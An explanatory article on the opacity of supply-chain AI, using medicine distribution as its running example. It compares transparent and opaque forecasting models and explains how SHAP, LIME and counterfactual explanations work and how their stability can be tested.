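# The black-box problem in supply-chain AI: the limits of explanation and the assessment of residual risk

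## What supply-chain AI decides and why its decisions are hard to explain

Supply-chain AI is software that uses machine learning to manage the supply of goods. Companies and public bodies use it to forecast demand, set order sizes, rate suppliers and shipments and, more recently, draft purchase orders and negotiate with vendors. Engineers choose a type of model and a measure of error, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit past records, so no engineer writes the rule that turns inputs into an answer. A model may have thousands or billions of these numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything a buyer or a pharmacist would recognise.

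People can see the inputs and outputs of an opaque model, or black box, but those responsible for it cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A transparent model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The black-box problem is that people have to approve, defend or correct an opaque model's decisions without being able to give the reasons for them. A clothing retailer may accept this because a bad order usually results in unsold stock, but a bad order can do more harm at a supplier of hospital medicines.

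### What the systems take in and put out

A forecasting model estimates demand from past sales or consumption, the time of year and facts about each location, often giving a range of possible amounts with a probability for each. Replenishment software then calculates how much to order or send from that estimate, the stock on hand and the stock already on its way.

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from design to national use. Sierra Leone supplies free medicines to pregnant women and to children under five, and delivers them to clinics once a quarter. Its National Medical Supplies Agency used to divide the stock among 16 districts largely with an Excel tool. The tool missed seasonal swings, and district pharmacists often changed its figures by hand. The new system takes monthly consumption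 records from a government health database, and stock levels and expiry dates from the warehouse software. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, forecasts demand for each product at each facility, and an optimiser then divides the national stock among the facilities. Planners can override the result, but they seldom moved far from it, and the computed and actual allocations overlapped by 89% to 100%.

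The agency began in May 2023 with five randomly selected districts. Those districts consumed an estimated 19% more of the allocated products than a comparison group that the researchers built from the other eleven, and other estimation methods gave between 15% and 27%. The government then extended the system to every public health facility. The results are good evidence of an average benefit, though from only five treated districts. They are weaker evidence about stockouts, which an approver of such a system would fear most. Stockouts fell by 4.6%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers expected this because they had not set the optimiser to minimise stockouts, an objective that can be met by undersupplying a few busy facilities so that all the others stay full.

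Scoring models take a record about a supplier, shipment or route and produce a number or rank, such as the chance that a supplier will fail to deliver, the likely delay by sea compared with air, or the likelihood that a customs declaration is false. A person then decides what to do with the result, or a fixed threshold triggers an action. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, runs inbound cargo through its Automated Targeting System, whose risk scores help officers choose which containers to inspect. In *Explainability in Supply Chain Operational Risk Management*, Nimmy, Hussain and colleagues (2021) already described every AI technique that researchers had developed for managing operational risk in supply chains as a black box.

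A language-model agent is a system that uses a large language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to take actions such as placing orders. Its inputs include supplier emails, invoices, instructions and database search results, and its outputs include messages, purchase orders and agreed terms. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* reports that the food-supply company GrubMarket has introduced an agent that prepares purchase orders from suppliers' documents, and that staff can review each draft before they create the order. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites the website of the software firm Pactum, which claims that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Both accounts rely on the vendors' claims, and calling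 a product an "agent" does not establish how much of its work a language model does. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that companies whose agents already close deals have yet to settle how much authority to give them.

### Where the opacity comes from

A model is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot follow how it works, so the same software may be opaque to its buyer and clear to its maker. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell drew a widely used distinction between three possible sources of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises them as deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between the mathematics of very large models and the way people reason.

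Secrecy is common in purchased supply-chain software. A vendor may decline to disclose which inputs the model uses or what data trained it, because competitors could copy them. A customs authority has a stronger reason for secrecy, since smugglers who knew the scoring rules could pack their containers to avoid being flagged. Besold and Uckelman accept that secrecy is hard to remedy and that in some cases it should remain. An ordinary commercial buyer can remedy it with a contract that includes inspection rights.

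Lack of expertise can make an AI system's decisions hard to explain even when the vendor hides nothing. In *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) describe two ways manufacturers typically get their AI. Either engineers who know the factory learn machine learning as they go, or an AI team with little background in manufacturing builds the system for them. They argue that decisions become hard to trace in both cases, and their examples include unfair bias in choosing suppliers and wrong conclusions from models that nobody retrained. Training and recruitment can narrow the gap in expertise.

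Inspection rights and training do little to make a very large model easier to explain. A single decision tree is easy to read because it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A random forest may average several hundred such trees, and even the person who built it cannot summarize that average briefly. *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation* (D'Elia, Termine and Flammini, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. Semantic opacity means that the model's internal quantities do not match concepts that people in the trade use, such as "yard congestion". Mechanistic opacity means that too many parts interact for anyone to work out how they produced a given output.

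D'Elia and colleagues add a problem that would remain even if both kinds of opacity disappeared. A model learns which things occur together, not what causes what. In their example, a model of a freight terminal forecasts recurring train delays at peak hours, which coincide with heavy truck traffic. Even if a manager knew for certain that the model had relied on truck traffic for the forecast, the manager would still not know whether rerouting the trucks would reduce the delays.

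Burrell separated the forms of opacity for a practical purpose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends her typology to AI governance, takes from her the principle that different forms require different remedies. If a hospital group's staff cannot understand a model because of its size, paying for access to the vendor's source code is the wrong remedy. Besold and Uckelman are more hopeful about a shared remedy, and hold that systems able to explain themselves could address both lack of expertise and the mismatch of scale. But they ask only for sufficiently accurate explanations, and an explanation short enough for a busy planner has to leave out most of what a large model computed. Each case needs testing to see whether the explanation leaves out the part that mattered.

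### Forecast, optimiser and order rule

Burrell wrote about classification and ranking systems, such as filters that accept or reject. Supply-chain software more often passes a decision through several components, which is itself a source of opacity. This opacity arises in the Sierra Leone system, for example, even though its designers have published their methods and the government owns the software.

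For each product, the optimiser looks for the division of stock that leaves the least expected unmet demand. In simplified form, let Dᵢ be the uncertain demand at clinic i, aᵢ the amount sent there and S the stock available. The optimiser then minimises

Σ E[max(Dᵢ − aᵢ, 0)], subject to Σ aᵢ ≤ S.

An extra unit at clinic i helps only if demand there exceeds aᵢ, so its expected benefit is the probability P(Dᵢ > aᵢ). At the best allocation, this probability is the same for every clinic that receives anything. Otherwise, moving a unit from a clinic with a lower probability to one with a higher probability would reduce the expected shortfall.

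Suppose there are 100 vials for two clinics. The forecast treats every level of demand from 0 to 120 as equally likely at clinic A, and every level from 0 to 80 as equally likely at clinic B. The best split is 60 and 40, which leaves each clinic with a one-in-two chance of running short. If clinic B's forecast then changes to the same range as clinic A's, each clinic gets 50. Clinic A loses ten vials although its patients, stock and forecast are unchanged. The loss results from how the optimiser combines the two forecasts, so a pharmacist at clinic A cannot find the reason in her clinic's forecast alone, or in the optimiser's formula, which was the same both times. With hundreds of clinics, the reason is spread across all their forecasts.

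The components also affect one another before the system makes any decision. Chung and colleagues trained their forecasting model to give extra weight to facilities likely to run short of stock, because errors there harm the final allocation most. An auditor who checked the forecasts for accuracy alone would be applying a standard that the designers had deliberately set aside. For clinics with poor records, the system also pulls the forecast towards a simpler estimate based on the local population. Further rules then assign each batch to a warehouse according to distance, stock and expiry date. Commercial systems commonly add pack sizes, minimum orders and spending caps, any of which can change the final figure.

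The data can also hide the reason for a forecast. Clinics record the medicine they hand out but not the patients they turn away, so a month when a clinic ran out looks like a month of low demand in the consumption record. A model that uses this record without correcting for the shortage will forecast low demand again.

### The duty to explain and the evidence for it

When an order goes wrong, the hospital asks the distributor for an explanation, not the distributor's software vendor. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation bears the legal duty for an automated decision, but that the organisation that must explain the decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The software provider, the cloud provider and the maker of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence.

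Companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions it ran under, the documents it retrieved, the configuration and thresholds in force, or the processing that followed. Vendors also replace hosted models, so a system that a buyer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. For a replenishment system, the equivalent missing records would be the forecast version, the stock figure at the hour of the calculation, and any cap or minimum that applied that day. Without these records, the buyer cannot rerun the decision. That rules out most ways of explaining it afterwards, because they work by changing the inputs and observing how the same model's output changes.

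Jankov and Piernot take their examples from hiring, credit and customer complaints, where the decision affects an individual. Most supply decisions affect organisations, and whether a hospital has a legal right to an explanation depends on the country and the contract. Even without such a right, a regulator investigating a shortage or a hospital deciding whether to renew its contract will expect the distributor to explain its decisions. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* calls information the lifeblood of accountability and describes large asymmetries of information and expertise around these systems. A buyer can correct part of this imbalance by requiring, before signing, version records, change logs and the means to rerun past decisions. These measures address secrecy but do not make the model easier to interpret.

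### What makes a supply chain high-stakes

People cannot safely go without some goods, such as essential medicines. Chung and colleagues cite a World Health Organization assessment of health facilities in several African countries, which found that on average fewer than 40% of essential maternal medicines were readily available. Patients who find a medicine out of stock may pay inflated private prices or forgo treatment. In Sierra Leone, where 717 mothers die for every 100,000 live births, officials of the supplies agency said that about 42% of facility requests went unfulfilled before the new system.

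Health facilities can run short of a medicine even when the country has enough of it. In one district in early 2022, 10% of the facilities with earlier stockouts were still short, while 22% of the facilities with stock had more than they needed. The harm in such a case comes from how the medicine is allocated, which the software now decides.

Whether anyone can repair a mistake depends on whether a substitute exists and how long new stock takes to arrive. A supermarket short of one brand of rice can sell another, but a hospital pharmacist often cannot exchange one injectable drug for another without a doctor's decision and a new dose. A clinic with quarterly deliveries that receives too little in June may wait until September. Poor roads and heavy rain can add to the delay, as Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes, and pregnant women, new mothers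 and young children are often the worst affected when stock arrives late. The contract between a distributor and its software vendor may provide for refunds and service credits, but the patient who goes without treatment is not a party to it and had no say in how much risk the two firms accepted.

### A running example and its terms

Later sections return to the following hypothetical case. A distributor of hospital medicines uses a replenishment model bought from a vendor. The model sets 5,000 critical order lines a week, where an order line is one product ordered for one destination in one order. The distributor can see the data that goes into the model and the quantity that comes out, but nobody on its staff can explain why the model produces a given quantity. They fear a serious under-order, meaning an order line so small that the hospital runs out before the next delivery. Staff can't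 realistically check every line by hand, since even one minute on each would take 83 hours a week.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, in this case an order too small to last. A control is a measure that prevents, catches or limits a harmful decision. Examples are a minimum order quantity and a pharmacist's review of unusual lines. Whoever approves the system has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

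Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. Safety stock is the amount held above expected demand, in case demand runs high or a delivery comes late. For example, a hospital uses an average of 40 vials of one product a week, with a standard deviation of 10. The distributor orders weekly, and the lead time is three weeks. The stock on hand, the stock on its way and today's order must together last four weeks, because next week's order will not arrive before then. Expected use over that period is 160 vials. If demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, the standard deviation over the four weeks is 10 × √4, or 20 vials. On the usual assumption that demand follows a bell-shaped distribution, the distributor needs a safety stock of 2.33 standard deviations, or 47 vials, to keep the chance of running out to about 1%. The stock on hand, on its way and ordered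 today must therefore total 207 vials.

If the model estimates average use at 30 vials a week instead of 40, it will aim for 120 plus 47, or 167 vials. This target still includes the safety stock of 47 vials, but real demand will on average use up 40 of them. The chance that the hospital runs out rises from 1% to about 36%. The distributor's staff can't tell this from the order, which is a plausible number among 5,000 others.

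## Deciding whether an opaque model is needed

An approver can ask whether the job needs an opaque model before looking for ways to explain one. If a transparent model produces orders that are about as good, staff can read the reason for an order from the model itself, and nobody has to produce and test a separate explanation. Records distorted by past stockouts can still cause errors in a transparent model's forecast, but staff can see how the forecast used those records.

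Simple exponential smoothing is a common transparent way to forecast demand:

new forecast = a × latest demand + (1 − a) × previous forecast

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the forecast follows recent demand. If a is 0.2, the previous forecast was 40 vials and the hospital used 60 last week, the new forecast is 44. If the forecast had fallen to 30, as in the running example, a pharmacist could check the weekly figures and find the weeks that lowered it.

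### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. She rejects the common belief that transparent models must be less accurate. When the data come as a table of meaningful quantities, she writes, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once the data are carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

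She also argues that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in a tenth of them, which for the distributor would be 500 order lines a week.

Opacity also makes it hard to adjust a model's output for information the model lacks. Rudin describes American judges who receive a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A pharmacist who hears that a ward is about to double its beds likewise cannot tell whether the model's recommended order already allows for the change. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS,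 which needs more than 130 inputs.

Rudin concedes that some high-stakes field might need an opaque model, though she had not found such a field in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends aiming for a transparent model as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most people never try. This puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the opaque model. But most of Rudin's evidence concerns predicting whether something will happen, such as an arrest or a cable failure. Forecasting each hospital's use of thousands of products is a different task, and her results don't establish whether it needs an opaque model.

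### What lost accuracy costs

Hospitals run out of stock when forecasts are inaccurate, so giving up accuracy for transparency can harm patients. In the running example, the safety stock of 47 vials is based on a standard deviation of 20 vials over four weeks. Suppose 20 vials is the typical error of the opaque model's forecast, and the best transparent model's is 24 vials, a fifth larger. With the same safety stock, the chance of running out rises from 1% to about 2.5%. If all 5,000 weekly order lines had the same risk as this one, about 125 would run out instead of 50.

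The distributor can bring the chance back to 1% by holding 56 vials of safety stock instead of 47. Nine extra vials are a small burden for a drug that keeps for years and is easy to buy, but a large one for a drug that expires within weeks. During a national shortage, there may be no extra vials to hold. So a loss of accuracy that is acceptable for one product can be dangerous for another.

Another objection is that a model may count as transparent and still explain little. A decision tree with twelve yes-or-no questions in a row can have 4,096 endpoints. A pharmacist can trace one order through the twelve questions, but she can't say how the tree treats antibiotics in general or whether one of its branches halves orders every August. Rudin describes transparency as a spectrum. For tabular data, she treats the number of elements in a model as a useful measure of interpretability, because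 people can handle only about seven items at once. Exponential smoothing is easier to understand than a large tree because it applies the same formula to every product, even if the value of a differs across thousands of them. A distributor could test whether a model is transparent by giving staff ten past cases and asking them to work out the orders. If they can't, the model is opaque to them, whatever its type.

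### How much accuracy opaque forecasts add

The M5 competition of 2020 measured the gap for retail sales. Its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*), gave entrants about five years of daily Walmart sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, along with prices and special events. Teams forecast the next 28 days of sales for every product in every store, and the organisers also added up these forecasts to judge them at higher levels. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, with software choosing the best version for each product in each store.

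Of 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat that benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast that repeats the last known figure. The winner, an undergraduate, had an error 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. He built 220 models and averaged six of them for each series. All 220 used gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it.

The 22.4% is an average over twelve levels of detail, from total sales down to one product in one store. The gain was much smaller at the detailed levels, as the table shows for four of them. The errors are relative to the usual day-to-day change in each series, and lower is better.

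| What the forecast covers | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products in all stores | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| All products in one store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| One product in all stores | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| One product in one store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

A hospital order is for one product at one place, so the last row is the closest match to the distributor's problem, though an imperfect one. The organisers weighted each product by its dollar sales, which suits a retailer, but in a hospital a cheap injection can matter more than an expensive one. Makridakis and colleagues found that the winning teams had concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products and forecast the others less well. Their error measure also penalises forecasts that are too low and too high equally, and they had no data on Walmart's costs to work out how accuracy affected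 stock or shortages.

Newer models have not made the choice simpler. Pretrained forecasting models are large neural networks that learn from many series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a model with about 330 million adjustable parameters that Google released in August 2026. Public test data may have been included in a model's training data, so the researchers generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes and compared TimesFM-3's forecasts with those of classical statistical methods.

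Neither kind of method was better overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one scenario. The largest classical failures came when only two seasonal cycles of history were available. With four or more cycles, an automatic version of ARIMA, which forecasts from past values and past errors, was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series, but those series were generated by an ARIMA process, which favoured ARIMA. On sporadic demand, where most periods have no demand, TimesFM-3 did no better than simple benchmarks built from the series' own history. Many rarely used medicines have sporadic demand.

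TimesFM-3 is also of limited use for setting safety stock because it estimates demand only from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A distributor that wants a 1% chance of running out would have to estimate the 99th percentile some other way. The model's licence forbids commercial use in any case.

In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) mainly compared two opaque models, gradient boosting and a neural network that tracks each item's state under the planned prices and promotions. They used real sales in nine data sets from four retailers. Gradient boosting was clearly more accurate for fast sellers on six of the nine data sets, but the two models were about even for slow sellers. The comparison shows how much the relative accuracy of models depends on the product, though it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

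The most worrying result for a hospital supplier is that gradient boosting forecast as little as two thirds of actual sales for items that the researchers had kept out of training. At a hospital that uses 40 vials a week, that would mean a forecast of about 27, lower than the mistaken 30 in the running example. Removing the item's label from the inputs considerably reduced the loss of accuracy, but a buyer who looked only at average accuracy would not have known about the problem.

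Neither of the 2026 studies used hospital demand. The Sierra Leone project used real medicine records, but its 19% gain was over the old spreadsheet, so a buyer can't tell from it how much a well-made transparent model would have achieved.

### Readable rules for ordering and scheduling

Supply-chain software also chooses actions, and a readable forecast is little help if the rule for acting on it is opaque. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) tried to produce readable decision rules automatically. Their program generates a population of small decision trees, scores each in a simulated supply chain, and combines and alters the better ones over many generations. It chooses the action at each tree's endpoints by trial and error in the simulation.

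One task was to decide which of 100 orders a fictional company should make itself and which it should outsource. An order earned 100 units if it was on time and 50 if it was late, and outsourcing it cost 30. One evolved decision tree outsourced orders that needed more than four units of a certain component, a rule that a manager could read and dispute. On three lists of orders, the evolved trees earned between 1.2% and 2.6% less than the best opaque optimiser. Their earnings did not differ significantly from those of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error.

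The other task was to schedule production on laser-cutting machines so that all the orders were finished as early as possible. On four artificial lists of orders, the evolved trees produced schedules that took 0.5% to 2.3% longer than those from deep reinforcement learning, and on three of them the trees did slightly worse than random search. On 345 real orders from an Italian manufacturer, the trees' schedules took about 7% less time than those from deep reinforcement learning. But a rule that always put the order with the earliest due date first beat every other method, and its schedule took 13% less time than the trees' schedule.

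Genetti and colleagues conclude that readable trees perform on par with opaque methods and sometimes better. Their figures support a more limited claim, that readable trees lost little performance in two simulated problems. The result on the real orders is more useful to a buyer, because anyone who compared only the learned methods would have missed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

They also describe an earlier study by Baryannis, Dani and Antoniou with a less favourable result. A decision tree predicted delivery delays less accurately than a support vector machine, an opaque method that separates cases with a complex boundary. Baryannis and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy might be unacceptable where late deliveries are very costly, and acceptable where managers mainly want to know what causes delays. Both conditions apply to essential medicines, so the distributor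 has to measure the loss on its own products.

### A procedure for choosing

The distributor should first build the best transparent model it can, correcting the records for periods without stock, allowing for seasons and known events, and trying several methods. One option for sporadic demand is Croston's method, which divides the average size of a demand by the average time between demands. In the M5 data, its error when forecasting one product in one store was only about 5% higher than the winner's. The buyer should do this work or pay someone independent to do it, because a vendor has little reason to build a strong transparent competitor to its own product.

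The distributor should then have both models forecast the same past periods, using only data from before each period, and turn the forecasts into orders with the same rule. It can compare those orders with what hospitals used to work out how often each hospital would have run out and how much stock would have expired. Iyer and Dabbeeru do something similar by assigning a penalty of 1 to each unit ordered in excess and r/(1 − r) to each unit short, where r is the share of cases in which the order should cover demand. At r = 0.95 a missing unit counts as much as 19 surplus ones, and at 0.99 as much as 99. Such a ratio is hard to defend when the missing unit is a patient's treatment, so the distributor should also report shortages and waste separately. Otherwise a large reduction in waste could hide a rise in shortages.

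An average over all products can also hide the results for those that matter most. The distributor should repeat the comparison for critical medicines, slow-moving products, products new to the range, and hospitals with short records. Some of these groups will have very little data. If a hospital uses an antidote three times a year, a year of testing contains only three demands, and one more success for either model is almost no evidence that it is better. Pooling data from similar products helps, but it assumes that they behave alike.

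The accuracy gap should also hold in more than one period. When Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned their models, accuracy gains in the tuning periods correlated only weakly with gains in the next period, at 0.29 for the neural network and 0.05 for gradient boosting. A 3% advantage in last year's data may therefore be gone this year. Iyer and Dabbeeru advise anyone who adopts their findings to rerun every comparison on their own data.

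If the opaque model shows no reliable advantage on critical items, the distributor should use the transparent one for them, even if the opaque model performs better on average. If it does show an advantage, the next step is to price the extra safety stock the transparent model would need to match it, as with the nine vials. An opaque model is justified when it prevents shortages that affordable extra stock cannot. Rejecting it in that case only because nobody can explain it would leave more patients without medicine.

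### Combining transparent and opaque models

A distributor need not make the same choice for every product or every step. It could use a transparent model for medicines that have no substitute and an opaque one for the rest. The split should normally be by product rather than by hospital, because an optimiser that divides scarce stock can cut one hospital's share when another's forecast rises. Even with a split by product, the opaque model can still affect the supply of medicines that have no substitute if all the products share a budget or truck space, so those medicines need their own reserved share of it.

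Another design feeds an opaque forecast into a readable order rule, such as the one in the running example. If an order looks small, staff can see whether the forecast, the stock figure or the safety stock caused it. In that example, they would find that the model had forecast 30 vials a week when the hospital had been using 40. They would then know to question the forecast, even though they still wouldn't know why the model produced it.

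The distributor can make this design safer by running a transparent forecast alongside the opaque one. For critical items, it could base orders on the higher of the two, so the opaque model could raise an order above the transparent forecast but never lower it below that level. In the example, the order would then be based on 40 vials a week instead of 30. This protects one hospital but requires extra stock, and it works badly in a shortage, when a larger order for one hospital leaves less for the others. It also fails when both forecasts are too low for the same reason, such as uncorrected records of months without stock.

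In a research plan for freight terminals, D'Elia and colleagues propose a closer combination of neural networks and readable equations. The networks would turn raw data into quantities that operators recognise, such as yard congestion. Other methods would then work out which quantities affect which and fit equations to those relationships. Operators could use the equations to estimate what would happen if they rerouted trucks. The networks would stay opaque, so an operator who understood every equation could still be misled if a network had measured congestion wrongly.

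A distributor that chooses a fully transparent model can still keep an opaque one for comparison. Rudin accepts this use because the opaque model's accuracy gives developers a target. If the opaque model starts to forecast some group of products much better than the transparent one, the transparent model may be missing something that staff can look for and add, such as a seasonal pattern or a change in prescribing.

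## Explaining a forecast or score and testing the explanation

If the distributor keeps an opaque model for some of its medicines, staff who question an order will need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For forecasts and scores, this is usually an attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. An attribution can look sensible to a pharmacist and still misdescribe the model, so it needs testing just as the forecast does. The tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model relied on, and stability, the degree to which it stays the same when someone retrains the model or reruns the explanation method.

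### How SHAP divides a forecast

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a forecast among the model's inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the winnings grow when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join.

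Suppose a food wholesaler's model forecasts weekly sales of 100 cases with no promotion or holiday, 140 with only a promotion, 120 with only a holiday and 200 with both. Next week has both, and the manager wants to know why the forecast is 100 cases above normal. Adding the promotion first raises the forecast from 100 to 140, or by 40. Adding it after the holiday raises the forecast from 120 to 200, or by 80. The promotion's share of the increase is the average of the two, 60 cases. The holiday adds 20 cases if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, so its share is 40.

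The shares add up to the full 100, but they don't show how the model combines the two inputs. A promotion alone adds 40 and a holiday alone adds 20, so the other 40 comes from having both at once. SHAP splits that 40 equally between the two inputs. If a manager reads "promotion: 60" and repeats the promotion in an ordinary week, the forecast will rise by only 40. If she instead cancels the promotion in the holiday week, the forecast will fall by 80.

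For a model with M inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The second is the change in the forecast f when j is added to the inputs in S. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, as in the example.

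Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of dividing a model's output among its inputs has a certain set of desirable properties. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of the underlying game-theory rule: the shares add up to the total, players with identical effects get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. These properties make the division consistent, but they don't ensure that it answers the manager's question.

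The formula also needs forecasts based on only some of the inputs, and most trained models cannot run with an input missing. Software usually fills the gap with values from past records and averages the resulting forecasts. The choice of records can change the explanation. In the example, the reference was a week with neither a promotion nor a holiday. Suppose the reference records instead contain no holidays but a promotion in half the weeks. The starting forecast is then 120, the average of 100 and 140. When only the holiday is known, the forecast is 160, the average of 120 and 200. The promotion's share falls to 30 and the holiday's rises to 50. The model and its forecast of 200 have not changed, but the holiday now looks more important than the promotion. Anyone who reads a SHAP chart therefore needs to know which records served as the reference.

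For most models, an exact calculation becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, since 47 inputs have about 141 trillion subsets. Software then samples only some of the orders in which the inputs can be added. Hertel and colleagues used a common sampling method to explain one week-long electricity forecast with 2,184 input values, which took over four million model runs and about eight minutes. At that speed, explaining the results for 5,000 order lines would take about four weeks of computing. Models made of decision trees are an exception, because an algorithm can calculate their SHAP values exactly and quickly. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of SHAP's popularity to this algorithm.

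### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, and analysts now use it for forecasts too. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. In simplified form, it looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

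[ f(x + u) − f(x) − w·u ]²

where x is the case and u is a small random change to its inputs. A weight of 0.2 on last month's recorded use would mean that, near this case, each extra vial in the record adds about 0.2 vials to the weekly forecast.

LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from the original case. Suppose the model forecasts 30 vials a week when last month's recorded use was below 150 vials, and 40 when it was 150 or more. A hospital recorded 140. If the copies vary that figure by at most 5 vials, every forecast is 30, and LIME assigns recorded use no effect. If they vary it by up to 20, some copies reach 150, and LIME shows a positive effect. Both results are correct for the range they cover, but a pharmacist who saw only the first would wrongly rule out recorded use as the cause of the small order.

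A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision. Here, the forecast would have been 40 if the hospital had recorded 150 vials last month instead of 140. The pharmacist can check the recorded figure against what she knows. If the hospital was out of stock for three days that month, the figure is too low, which explains why the order is too small.

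A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the order. Finding it requires a way to compare different inputs, such as ten vials of recorded use and one day of lead time, and a different scale can produce a different counterfactual for the same order. The software may also propose a change that could never happen, such as high use of a product that the hospital did not have in stock. Asking for several counterfactuals and discarding the impossible ones is safer. A language-model agent can also write out reasons for its actions, but those reasons need separate tests.

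### Stability across reruns, retraining and similar models

The easiest test is to explain the same order several times without changing the model. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random draws, so their results can differ from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this kind of uncertainty in LIME is too important to overlook. The distributor could run the method twenty times, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the draws), and check whether the same inputs stay at the top with the same signs. With a fixed seed, the software produces an identical chart every time, so the explanation appears stable even if it would vary with other seeds. If the results differ, drawing more samples will usually bring them closer together.

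The next test is to retrain the model and explain it again. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this with records close to the distributor's own business. They used the delivery history of PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV, which covers antiretroviral medicines, rapid test kits and other health goods. Removing unusable records left 5,964 shipments to 38 countries. The models had to predict whether a shipment went by air rather than by truck or ship. Their 47 inputs were the quantity, value, unit price and weight, plus a yes-or-no indicator for each country and each of five product groups. The study left out freight cost and pack price because these nearly revealed the mode of transport.

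The researchers trained six models on 100 random splits of the data into training and test shipments. About 76% of the shipments went by air, so always predicting air would be right 76% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and three neural networks averaged between 83.3% and 85.0% accuracy. Gradient boosting reached 86.7% and a random forest 86.8%. For 20 of the splits, they used SHAP to explain 100 test shipments per model. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values and compared the rankings from every pair of splits.

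One measure of stability was the overlap between two top-five lists, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with three inputs in common contain seven different inputs, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Across retraining, the average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for a small neural network. Over all 47 inputs, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree models. Most of the 47 inputs barely matter, and the tree models changed the order of these low-ranked inputs when retrained. A buyer should therefore ask how stable the leading inputs are, because the model with the most stable overall ranking may not have the most stable leading inputs.

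Results from other fields also vary. Khan and colleagues retrained a solar-power model on five successively longer periods, and the same three inputs ranked highest every time. But *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of neural networks that read heart traces. The networks all performed well and differed only in their random seeds. The distributor can't assume either result for its own model, so it has to run the test.

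Explanations from before and after retraining can differ and both be accurate, because the two versions of the model may rely on different inputs. If they do, staff should discard the old explanation once the vendor updates the model, and they shouldn't assume that either version's leading inputs drive demand.

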